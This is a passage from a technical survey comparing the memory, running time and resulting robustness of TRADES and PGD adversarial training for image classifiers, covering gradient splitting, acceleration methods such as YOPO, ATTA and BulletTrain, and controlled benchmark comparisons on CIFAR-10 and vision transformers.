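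No such pair of measurements seems to exist for a model with a billion parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) comes closest in model size. It reports peak memory of about 25 GB for two kinds of adversarial training on the language model Pythia-1.4B, with batches of 8, but does not compare TRADES with PGD-AT. The case for a doubling in large models is therefore based on how backpropagation works and on arithmetic like that in the table.

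### Accumulation, recomputation and sharding

The simplest remedy is gradient accumulation, which processes the batch in chunks, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. In the example, two chunks of 64 images would give TRADES an effective batch of 128 per device with the same number of passes per image. This works because each image's loss depends only on its own two predictions. Contrastive losses compare each example with the rest of the batch, so they can't use gradient accumulation without modification, as *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) explains. The running total of the gradients has to stay in memory, and small chunks may leave the GPU partly idle. Attacks can also run in chunks. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) describes a memory-intensive attack that handled 8 CIFAR-10 images at a time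 on each device, or a single image from the larger ImageNet dataset.

Another option is to discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues found that keeping only the input to each layer made their training runs 30–40% slower. This is about what one extra forward pass should add to an ordinary iteration, which takes as much compute as three. The slowdown can be much smaller for TRADES, because only the weight update holds two sets of activations. Recomputing them there adds 2 forward passes to the 27 of a ten-step iteration, or 7%. For 128 images in the example, it would cut the update's activations from 118 GB to about 11 GB, so the peak would be the attack's 59 GB. Recomputing activations during the attack as well would add 12 passes in total, or 44%.

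Sharding divides the parameters, gradients and optimiser state among several devices. With eight GPUs, the 16.1 GB in the example falls to 2 GB per device, which raises the TRADES limit from 69 images per device to 84, still well short of 128. Korthikanti and colleagues also split the activations, so that each of $t$ devices holds $1/t$ of them. Those devices work on the same images, so the number of images per device barely changes, but the method allows training when even one image needs more memory than a single device has.

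Sharding the parameters adds communication to every pass, and adversarial training requires more passes. Before each one, every device must collect the weights it lacks from the others. By the communication model in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, gathering 2 GB of weights across eight devices means about 1.8 GB of traffic per device. Under either objective, a ten-step attack makes 20 passes, so it moves about 35 GB per device before the weight update starts. Sharding only the optimiser state and master weights, which account for 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, avoids these transfers during the attack.

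### Splitting the gradient exactly

The clean and attacked images don't have to go through the backward pass together. By the time of the weight update the attacked image is fixed, so the weights affect the TRADES loss only through the clean prediction and the attacked prediction. The chain rule gives the gradient as the sum of the effects through each, just as the derivative of a product $uv$ is $u'v + uv'$. Writing $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for stored copies of the clean and attacked predictions, which the program treats as constants,

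$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \nabla_\theta\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,\bar q\big)\Big] + \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The bracketed part needs activations only for the clean image, and the last part only for the attacked one. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) derives the same split for a version of TRADES that uses cross-entropy between the two predictions, but uses it to select informative training images rather than to save memory.

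In the earlier example, the clean prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the attacked prediction is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and $\beta = 6$. The gradient with respect to the attacked image's three scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, is $6(\bar q - \bar p)$, or (−2.4, 2.4, 0). For the clean image's scores, the cross-entropy contributes (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the divergence contributes (1.44, −1.20, −0.24), for a total of (1.24, −1.10, −0.14). Gradient descent moves against these gradients, so it raises the attacked image's score for the correct class and lowers the clean image's. Backpropagating each image's gradient through its own forward pass and adding the resulting weight gradients gives exactly the same result as the joint backward pass.

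A program can do this in the following order:

1. Keep the clean prediction that the attack computed.
2. Run the attacked image forward, save its prediction, and run the backward pass with the clean prediction held constant.
3. Release those activations, run the clean image forward, and run the backward pass with the attacked prediction held constant.
4. Add the gradients and update the weights.

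The count is still $2K + 7$, and only one set of activations is in memory at a time. In the example, TRADES would fit 128 images per device in 75 GB, like PGD-AT. The stored predictions take almost no space for an image classifier, but they can be large for a language model with a big vocabulary. With the split, the attack and the loss can't share one clean forward pass.

Halving the chunk size in gradient accumulation saves as much memory as the split, so the split is most useful when chunks can't be made smaller, either because the device can hold only one image's activations or because the network computes statistics over the whole chunk.

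Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, used the same principle for contrastive learning. They computed all outputs without keeping activations, stored the gradient of the loss with respect to each output, and then reran the batch in small pieces. The weight gradient was identical to that of the full batch, and training took about 20% longer because of the preliminary forward pass. In TRADES, the attack may already provide that pass. There appear to be no published measurements of the split for TRADES.

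### When the stored predictions don't match

The split is exact only if the stored predictions equal the network's predictions during the update. Batch normalisation breaks this condition in the original TRADES code because, as Pang and colleagues found, the code creates attacks in evaluation mode but updates the network in training mode. An extra clean forward pass in training mode, without storing activations, fixes this and raises the count from 27 to 28. The program must also prevent the extra pass from updating the layers' running averages a second time.

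Running the attack in training mode instead would avoid the extra pass but would probably lower clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained six networks with PGD-AT and found that clean accuracy was 0.9 to 1.9 points lower when the attack ran in training mode than when it ran in evaluation mode. Robust accuracy differed by less than 0.6 points in either direction.

Some programs feed the clean and attacked images through the network as one combined batch, so batch normalisation averages over both. Running them separately changes those averages and therefore the predictions. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers, make a second forward pass differ from the first unless the program restores the state of its random number generator.

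In data-parallel training, each device processes its own images and then averages its gradients with the others. The split makes two backward calls, so the program should postpone the averaging until after the second, or it will send the gradients twice. The PyTorch forum user's attack loop worked on one GPU but failed in distributed training, with an error about a variable modified before its gradient was ready. The cause was not confirmed in the thread, but a plausible one is that distributed PyTorch can overwrite batch normalisation averages at the start of each forward pass, and the loop makes two forward passes before the backward pass. Computing the clean prediction once, before the attack, would remove that conflict.

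### Cutting the gradient through the clean prediction

Some methods treat the clean prediction as a constant in the divergence and never add back the part of the gradient that runs through it. This resembles the split but trains on a different objective. In the example above, the gradient on the clean scores would be only the cross-entropy term, (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the update would raise the clean score for the correct class instead of lowering it. This also wouldn't avoid a backward pass, because the cross-entropy still needs a full one through the clean image.

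Waseda and colleagues make this cut on purpose, arguing that pulling clean predictions towards attacked ones corrupts the clean ones. They tested it in a modified TRADES that also trains on attacked images with their labels and gives clean images their own batch normalisation layers. With the cut, ResNet-18 reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.1% and 49.0% without it.

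## Running times and methods that shorten them

In the best-matched timings, TRADES took 9% longer than PGD-AT with a ten-step attack, 20% longer with three steps and 49% longer with one. These differences are slightly smaller than expected from the operation count. Results from other published ten-step comparisons vary from 9% less time for TRADES to 41% more, largely because the runs differed in code, schedule or hardware conditions. Most methods that speed up adversarial training save a smaller share of training time with TRADES than with PGD-AT, and some also remove much of the robustness that TRADES provides.

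### Timings on the same hardware

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes ATTA, which starts each attack from the perturbation found in the previous epoch. They trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard attacks and with ATTA, using one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The table gives training time and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

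| Attack | Steps (K) | PGD-AT | TRADES | Time ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA | 1 | 134 min, 51.0% | 199 min, 54.5% | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| ATTA | 3 | 267 min, 52.6% | 320 min, 56.4% | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| ATTA | 10 | 690 min, 54.3% | 752 min, 57.3% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Standard | 1 | 435 min, 22.3% | 592 min, 35.5% | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| Standard | 3 | 785 min, 41.4% | 861 min, 54.2% | 1.10 | 1.44 |
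| Standard | 10 | 2,027 min, 47.1% | 2,028 min, 56.6% | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The ATTA runs are the fairest comparison of TRADES and PGD-AT because both used the same 40-epoch schedule. In ATTA's version of TRADES, the attack maximizes the cross-entropy on the label instead of the KL divergence, so it needs no clean prediction and the number of passes falls from 2K + 7 to 2K + 6. TRADES took 65, 53 and 62 minutes longer than PGD-AT at one, three and ten attack steps. The difference stayed roughly constant, as expected if TRADES adds three passes regardless of the number of steps, but three passes should have taken about 90 minutes at the speed of the ten-step PGD-AT run.

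With standard attacks, TRADES appears to take no longer than PGD-AT at ten steps, probably because the two were trained for different numbers of epochs. For these runs, Zheng and colleagues used each method's published code with its recommended settings and do not list the epochs. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained TRADES for 76 epochs in *BulletTrain*. If the TRADES runs in the table also ran for 76 epochs and recomputed the clean prediction at every attack step, the ten-step run took 0.74 minutes per pass per epoch. The ten-step ATTA run under PGD-AT took 0.75.

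Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, also timed both objectives with ten-step attacks, on V100 GPUs. They trained TRADES for 100 epochs and PGD-AT for 120, so only the times per epoch are comparable. They measured robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Network | PGD-AT | TRADES | Ratio per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
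| ResNet-18 | 4.9 hours, 41.4% | 5.7 hours, 44.2% | 1.41 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 45.2 hours, 45.5% | 34.3 hours, 45.1% | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-AT for 60 epochs | 17.1 hours, 48.9% | 34.3 hours, 45.1% | 1.21 |

The last two rows use the same TRADES run. The longer PGD-AT run took 32% more time per epoch than the shorter one, a larger difference than the 17% expected between the objectives from the count. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that exact times vary with the device, its drivers and the library versions.

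Other papers give times that do not allow a comparison between TRADES and PGD-AT. *You Only Propagate Once* (Dinghuai Zhang, Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports times for PGD-AT on a WideResNet-34 with a GTX 1080 Ti, but for TRADES on the much smaller PreAct-ResNet-18 with a P100. Debenedetti and colleagues report that one 400-epoch run of ten-step TRADES took more than 16 days on four V100s, or over 1,500 GPU-hours. They call the network WideResNet-76-10, probably a misprint for the WideResNet-70-16 in their experiments. They give no matching time for PGD-AT, but it would have taken about two and a half days less if time were proportional to the number of passes.

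### Evidence of recomputed clean predictions

Hua and colleagues measured how much time a shorter attack saves in TRADES. Their baseline, which trained WideResNet-34-10 with a ten-step attack, took 44.8 hours on one NVIDIA GPU and reached 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The table compares their measured speed-ups with the counts 2K + 7, for code that computes the clean prediction once per attack, and 3K + 6, for code that recomputes it at every step.

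| Attack steps (K) | Robust accuracy | Measured speed-up | Predicted by 2K + 7 | Predicted by 3K + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 53.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 54.0% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 54.5% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The 3K + 6 count is within 10% of every measurement, whereas the 2K + 7 count is 12% to 19% too low every time. The TRADES code in these experiments therefore probably recomputed the clean prediction. If so, storing it would have shortened the ten-step runs by about a quarter.

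The paper's formula counts each attack step as one unit of work and the weight update as another. It predicts a speed-up of 5.5 for a one-step attack, but the measured value was 3.7. The prediction is too high because a TRADES update takes much more work than an attack step.

### Why running time and FLOPs differ

Part of every epoch is spent on work that does not depend on the number of passes, such as loading images. For ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D, *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with a 20-step attack, a factor of 6.4. Counting passes predicts a factor of 14.3. Both times would fit that count if about 11 seconds of each epoch were fixed overhead. Such overhead reduces the percentage difference between TRADES and PGD-AT because it adds the same number of seconds to both.

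Overhead also reduces the benefit of shorter attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), ResNet-18 trained on face images in 3.10 hours with ten attack steps and in 2.14 hours with three to five, a saving of 31%. Going by the count, the saving should have been 43% to 61%, although the two runs also used different training methods. For language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* describes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. It cut training time by 31.8% on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, almost exactly matching the reduction in FLOPs. On a 3-billion-parameter model it cut training time by only 12.7%, less than the reduction in FLOPs. The paper attributes the shortfall to overhead such as launching GPU operations, synchronisation and moving data.

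A timing therefore measures one program on one machine. It can show how long that program takes, including inefficiencies that a FLOP count misses, but comparing two timings isolates the effect of the training objective only if the code and all other conditions match. Because TRADES needs more memory than PGD training, even matched runs can mislead if their batch size suits only one of the two. Sometimes the experimental set-up determines the times. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), for example, simulates several machines mainly on a single GPU and warns against treating its epoch times as a comparison of real distributed systems.

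### Reusing one backward pass

*Adversarial Training for Free!* gets around the limit of one attack step per weight update by training on the same batch several times in a row. Each repetition has three stages:

1. Run the perturbed images forward and backward once, computing gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradients.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradients, and clip it to the budget.

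After m repetitions, the program moves to the next batch, starting from the perturbation it has just used. It divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates matches that of ordinary training. The disadvantages are that each perturbation update uses gradients from before the latest weight update, and that clean accuracy falls if m is large.

With m = 8, a WideResNet-32-10 took 785 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD-AT. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD-AT. The paper's abstract says the method is 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training, but the body gives 3 to 30. Training an ImageNet model with the method took about two days on four P100s, and the model had 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. Two earlier ImageNet projects had used 53 P100s and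 128 V100s.

Those results are from 2019. More recently, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 fast methods in a single codebase, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The free method took 33 minutes and PGD-AT took 117, but the free method's accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 44.3% against 50.5%. Both accuracy figures are for models that average their weights over training. The benchmark does not include TRADES.

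In principle, the free method also works for TRADES. The clean cross-entropy does not depend on the attacked image, so the gradient of the full TRADES loss with respect to that image's pixels is β times the gradient the attack needs, and it has the same sign. But each update would still have to run the clean image forward and backward, so an iteration would take 6 passes, twice the 3 that PGD-AT takes.

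YOPO, the method in *You Only Propagate Once*, runs most attack steps through only the first layer of the network. If $f_0$ is the first layer and $\delta$ the perturbation, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L.$$

Computing $p$ takes a forward and backward pass through the network. YOPO computes $p$ once, holds it fixed for several perturbation updates that take little compute, and then computes it again. YOPO-5-3 runs five rounds of three updates, so it updates the perturbation 15 times with five full forward and backward passes. Under PGD-AT, YOPO also collects weight gradients from those passes and uses them for the weight update.

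The YOPO paper reports that training WideResNet-34 took 476 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and reached 48.0% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD-AT took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.0%. Much of this 5.7-fold speed-up came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Per epoch, YOPO was about 2.2 times as fast.

The results for TRADES are mixed. With β = 1 and the same 105 epochs, YOPO cut the training time on PreAct-ResNet-18 from 633 minutes to 259 and raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1%. On WideResNet-34-10, Hua and colleagues found that a setting that needed slightly less computation made TRADES 3.1 times as fast but reduced robust accuracy from 49.1% to 45.3% with β = 1, and from 56.6% to 46.6% with β = 6. Zheng and colleagues could not get the published YOPO code for TRADES to converge.

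### Single-step attacks and their sudden failure

The simplest way to save time is to take only one attack step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this, moving each pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. Taking one step instead of ten cuts the number of passes by 78% for PGD-AT and 67% for TRADES.

Training with a single gradient step can fail because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. The network can learn a loss surface on which the step lands on a harmless image, while damaging images remain elsewhere within the budget. Robust accuracy then drops suddenly to almost zero, although clean accuracy stays high and the network appears to resist the training attack as intended. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting from a random point within the budget makes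 it less likely, but this does not always prevent it.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM with a random start took 32 minutes and averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. Newer single-step methods were more accurate. LIET reached 50.0% in 43 minutes, close to the 50.5% that PGD-AT reached in 117 minutes. GradAlign, which penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, reached 48.0% but took 94 minutes, only 23 fewer than PGD-AT.

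Single-step training works poorly with TRADES. When Hua and colleagues combined the random-start method with TRADES, clean accuracy rose to 93.9% but robust accuracy fell to 4.5%, and adding GradAlign did not help. A one-step TRADES run by Zheng and colleagues did better but reached only 35.5% robust accuracy. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, adding a second step raised robust accuracy to 50.6%, and the run was still three times as fast as the ten-step baseline.

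### Carrying perturbations between epochs

ATTA saves each perturbation for the next epoch instead of discarding it after the weight update. The network changes only a little between epochs, so an old perturbation usually still works, and one or two more steps can strengthen it. In a test on CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch over ten epochs produced the same loss as a standard 12-step attack.

Training programs randomly crop and flip images, so a saved perturbation may no longer line up with its image. ATTA therefore records each transformation and reverses it before saving the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6% under PGD-AT and from 54.5% to 48.4% under TRADES. The network also changes quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so ATTA discards all saved perturbations every ten epochs.

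ATTA also works with TRADES. It works better when the attack maximizes the loss on the true label instead of the divergence from the clean prediction, because the clean prediction shifts as the network learns while the label stays fixed. With one attack step, this change raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 54.5%.

Zheng and colleagues report that one-step ATTA made PGD-AT about 15 times as fast, but carrying perturbations over accounts for only part of this. Ten-step ATTA was 2.9 times as fast as the standard method with the same number of attack steps, so that part of the speedup must come from the schedule or the code. Cutting ATTA from ten steps to one made training a further 5.1 times as fast under PGD-AT and 3.8 times as fast under TRADES. ATTA also depends on training on each image repeatedly. In a run that uses most images only once, it would have no earlier perturbations to carry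 over for those images.

### Attacking only some images

BulletTrain varies the number of attack steps by image. It takes no steps on images that the network already misclassifies, up to two on images that the network classifies confidently, and ten on those near the decision boundary. It identifies the boundary images by the network's confidence on the clean image, and estimates their share of the batch from robust accuracy on earlier batches. TRADES already computes the clean prediction, so this sorting adds almost no computation, but PGD-AT would need one extra forward pass.

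On average, 28% of the images received the full ten steps. This cut TRADES training from about 45 hours to 20, a 2.2-fold speedup, and robust accuracy fell from 56.6% to 56.4%. Under a 100-step attack with ten restarts, the robust accuracies of the accelerated and standard models were within 0.01 points of each other. This method preserved robustness better than any other acceleration that Hua and colleagues tested on TRADES, although they did not use AutoAttack.

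Coreset selection shortens training by temporarily leaving out some of the images. After a warm-up on the full dataset, Dolatabadi and colleagues' method attacks every image, computes approximate gradients, and picks a weighted subset whose combined gradient is close to that of the whole dataset. Training continues on this subset until the next selection, 20 epochs later in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The method saves about the same proportion of time under TRADES and PGD-AT because it drops the clean and attacked versions of an image together. With half the data, ResNet-18 trained about twice as fast. Robust accuracy fell from 44.2% to 41.5% under TRADES but rose from 41.4% to 45.2% under PGD-AT.

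Training on the full dataset for fewer epochs may work better than using coresets. On WideResNet-28-10, PGD-AT with coresets took 1,364 minutes and reached 42.2% robust accuracy. PGD-AT on the full dataset for half as many epochs took 1,024 minutes and reached 48.9%, with higher clean accuracy. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not run the same test for TRADES.

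## Controlled comparisons of the resulting models

When only the training objective differs, TRADES usually gives one to two percentage points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than PGD-AT, and about two points less clean accuracy. The first published comparison reported a robust accuracy gain of almost ten points, but most of that came from differences in training length and weight decay. Under some settings, TRADES can produce a network that only looks robust.

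### The original ten-point gap

Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps, then compared it with the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues under the same 20-step PGD attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Compared with PGD training, TRADES with β = 6 gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With β = 1, it beat PGD training on both. Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps barely changed the robust accuracy of the β = 6 model (56.43%), but AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%. Each row is a single model, with no estimate of the variation between runs.

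The two models also had different training schedules. Pang and colleagues reviewed the published code of more than 20 methods and found that the PGD-AT model had trained for 200 epochs, while the TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. The PGD-AT baseline therefore used more computation. Even with only seven attack steps, its 200 epochs take 3,400 passes per training image, compared with 2,052 for 76 epochs of ten-step TRADES.

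### Early stopping

The long schedule hurt robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy throughout. Robust accuracy jumped when the learning rate first fell, at epoch 100, then declined for the rest of the run, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it when they ran the TRADES code past its usual stopping point.

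| Objective | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The best TRADES checkpoint leads the final PGD-AT model by 7.3 points. The gap is less than one point when both methods are compared at their best checkpoints or both at their final ones, with a different method ahead in each case. Under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used, the best PGD-AT checkpoint reached 57.7%, slightly above the published TRADES result.

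Rice and colleagues picked these checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well there. The bias is probably small. When they used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point for a smaller network, its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. They did not repeat the main runs with different random seeds. They describe their WideResNet-28-10 as the architecture used for TRADES, but TRADES used the deeper WideResNet-34-10, so PGD-AT caught up with TRADES while using a somewhat smaller network.

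Other results fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found a gap of 9.5 points when they ran each method's published code, but only 3.0 points when both methods used ten-step ATTA on the same 40-epoch schedule. In the timing runs of Dolatabadi and colleagues, PGD-AT was more robust after 60 epochs than after 120. Stopping a 200-epoch run soon after epoch 100 saves nearly half the computation, far more than the 15% saved by switching from ten-step TRADES to ten-step PGD-AT.

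### Weight decay

Early stopping cannot fully explain why PGD-AT caught up with TRADES, because the original TRADES model was also stopped early. Pang and colleagues attributed much of the rest to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002. The two codebases also differed in whether batch normalisation ran in training or evaluation mode during the attack.

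Pang and colleagues trained models with each objective at eight combinations of these settings, with ε = 8/255. The table gives each model's clean accuracy, followed by its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Weight decay | Mode in attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | Training | 82.52%, 48.51% | 80.23%, 48.96% | 0.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | Evaluation | 83.48%, 48.75% | 81.45%, 49.06% | 0.31 |
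| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | Training | 86.14%, 48.72% | 84.50%, 50.94% | 2.22 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | Training | 86.07%, 52.19% | 84.04%, 53.83% | 1.64 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | Evaluation | 87.38%, 51.93% | 85.48%, 53.80% | 1.87 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | Training | 86.73%, 49.03% | 84.50%, 51.18% | 2.15 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | Training | 86.97%, 53.26% | 85.87%, 54.22% | 0.96 |
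| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | Evaluation | 87.62%, 53.14% | 86.43%, 54.39% | 1.25 |

In all eight cases, TRADES was 0.3 to 2.2 points more robust than PGD-AT and 1.1 to 2.3 points less accurate on clean images. Weight decay affected robust accuracy more than the choice of objective did. On WideResNet-34-10, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of robust accuracy to PGD-AT and 2.9 to TRADES.

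The table also shows how PGD-AT could appear better than TRADES. On WideResNet-34-10, PGD-AT reached 52.19% with the settings of Rice and colleagues, while TRADES reached 51.54% with its original settings (weight decay of 0.0002 and evaluation mode). When both use the higher weight decay, TRADES is ahead again.

The choice of test attack also affects the comparison, since PGD overstated the robustness of the PGD-AT models slightly more than that of the TRADES models. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the two ResNet-18 models trained in training mode were nearly tied, at 53.58% and 53.60%, and the corresponding gap on WideResNet-34-10 was 0.8 points instead of 1.6.

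Pang and colleagues repeated one TRADES configuration, WideResNet-34-10 with the higher weight decay and evaluation mode, with five random seeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the gain of almost two points is unlikely to be due to chance. The ResNet-18 gains are small enough to be due to chance. They retrained each objective from its own released code, so minor details such as the attack's random start may still have differed between objectives.

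### Ten baseline runs and half a million extra images

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared TRADES and PGD adversarial training in a single codebase, with early stopping on a separate validation set. They trained WideResNet-28-10 with ten attack steps, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional images from a larger collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. They tested the models with a combination of two parts of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, another strong attack.

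The PGD-AT baseline was trained ten times in each data setting. For every other method, two models were trained, and the one with the higher robust accuracy on the validation set was reported.

| Objective | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, with extra images | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (average of ten) | 50.80% | 58.41% | 84.85% | 90.93% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 82.74% | 88.36% |
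| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 80.51% | 90.45% |

Across the ten baseline runs, robust accuracy had a spread of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.25 with the extra images. TRADES gained 1.1 and 1.0 points respectively, more than four times the spread. The TRADES result is the better of two runs and the baseline is an average of ten, which favors TRADES by only about 0.1 points, or around half the spread. The loss of clean accuracy is less certain on CIFAR-10 alone, where the baseline varied by 1.2 points. With the extra images, TRADES lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, about ten times the spread.

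The extra images raised robust accuracy by more than seven points under both objectives, far more than switching from PGD-AT to TRADES did. The gain from TRADES was almost the same with and without the extra images. Gowal and colleagues also trained larger networks with PGD-AT, but their larger TRADES models included several other improvements, so it is unclear from those runs whether the gain persists at that size.

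### Which part of TRADES helps

TRADES differs from PGD-AT in both the attack and the weight update. Gowal and colleagues separated these two differences by swapping the attacks. The results below are for CIFAR-10 only.

| Loss in the weight update | Loss the attack increases | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy on the label | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% |
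| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy on the label | 83.01% | 52.76% |

The gain in robustness comes from the weight update. PGD-AT became less robust when trained with the TRADES attack, while TRADES became more robust with the PGD-AT attack. This second combination, which ATTA also uses, takes 26 passes instead of 27. With the extra images, however, TRADES did better with its own KL attack, reaching 59.45% robust accuracy compared with 58.98% with the PGD-AT attack.

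The benefit therefore comes from the part of TRADES that accounts for three of its four extra passes, so an attack that takes less compute cannot remove most of the extra computation.

Later losses still compare clean and attacked predictions, but in a different form. MART, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. In the tests above, MART trained on CIFAR-10 alone was as robust as TRADES but had lower clean accuracy. With the extra images, it was slightly less robust than PGD-AT.

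The decoupled KL loss, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the gradient of the divergence. Let $a$ and $b$ be the network's scores for the clean and attacked images before it converts them to the probabilities $p$ and $q$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial b_k} = q_k - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_k} = p_k \sum_j p_j\big[(a_k - a_j) - (b_k - b_j)\big].$$

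The gradient on the attacked scores is the same as for cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the label. The gradient on the clean scores is the same as for a weighted squared error between the gaps in pairs of clean scores and the gaps in the same pairs of attacked scores. Writing these as two losses lets the user weight each one independently, whereas β scales both together. The method still needs both predictions and both backward passes, so the computation stays at 2K + 7 when the weights change.

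### Vision transformers

The results so far are all for convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. Vision transformers are more sensitive to the training procedure. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them adversarially for 40 epochs with ten attack steps. Without a limit on the size of each gradient, one of their larger networks, ViT-B, ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing.

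They also proposed a warm-up that weakens the attack early in training by blocking some of its gradients and masking the perturbation on some patches. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for the three small networks they trained with both objectives.

| Network | PGD-AT | TRADES | PGD-AT with warm-up | TRADES with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62% | 46.25% | 45.99% | 47.02% |
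| ConViT-Ti | 29.65% | 44.65% | 45.42% | 46.75% |
| Swin-Ti | 43.98% | 45.74% | 45.31% | 46.36% |

Without the warm-up, TRADES led by 15 points on ConViT-Ti, but only because PGD-AT trained poorly there, with a clean accuracy of just 53%. With the warm-up, TRADES led by 1.0 to 1.3 points on all three networks, close to its advantage on WideResNets. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, the differences with warm-up were −1.2, +0.2 and −0.8 points. The Imagenette accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test on 500 images. If so, a one-point difference is only five images.

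The training conditions differed between the two objectives. Only the PGD-AT runs used CutMix and Mixup, which combine training images. Mo and colleagues also tuned the warm-up length for PGD-AT but fixed it at ten epochs for TRADES. In their PGD-AT runs on larger transformers, adding CutMix and Mixup raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 to 1.6 points, which is as large as the difference between the objectives.

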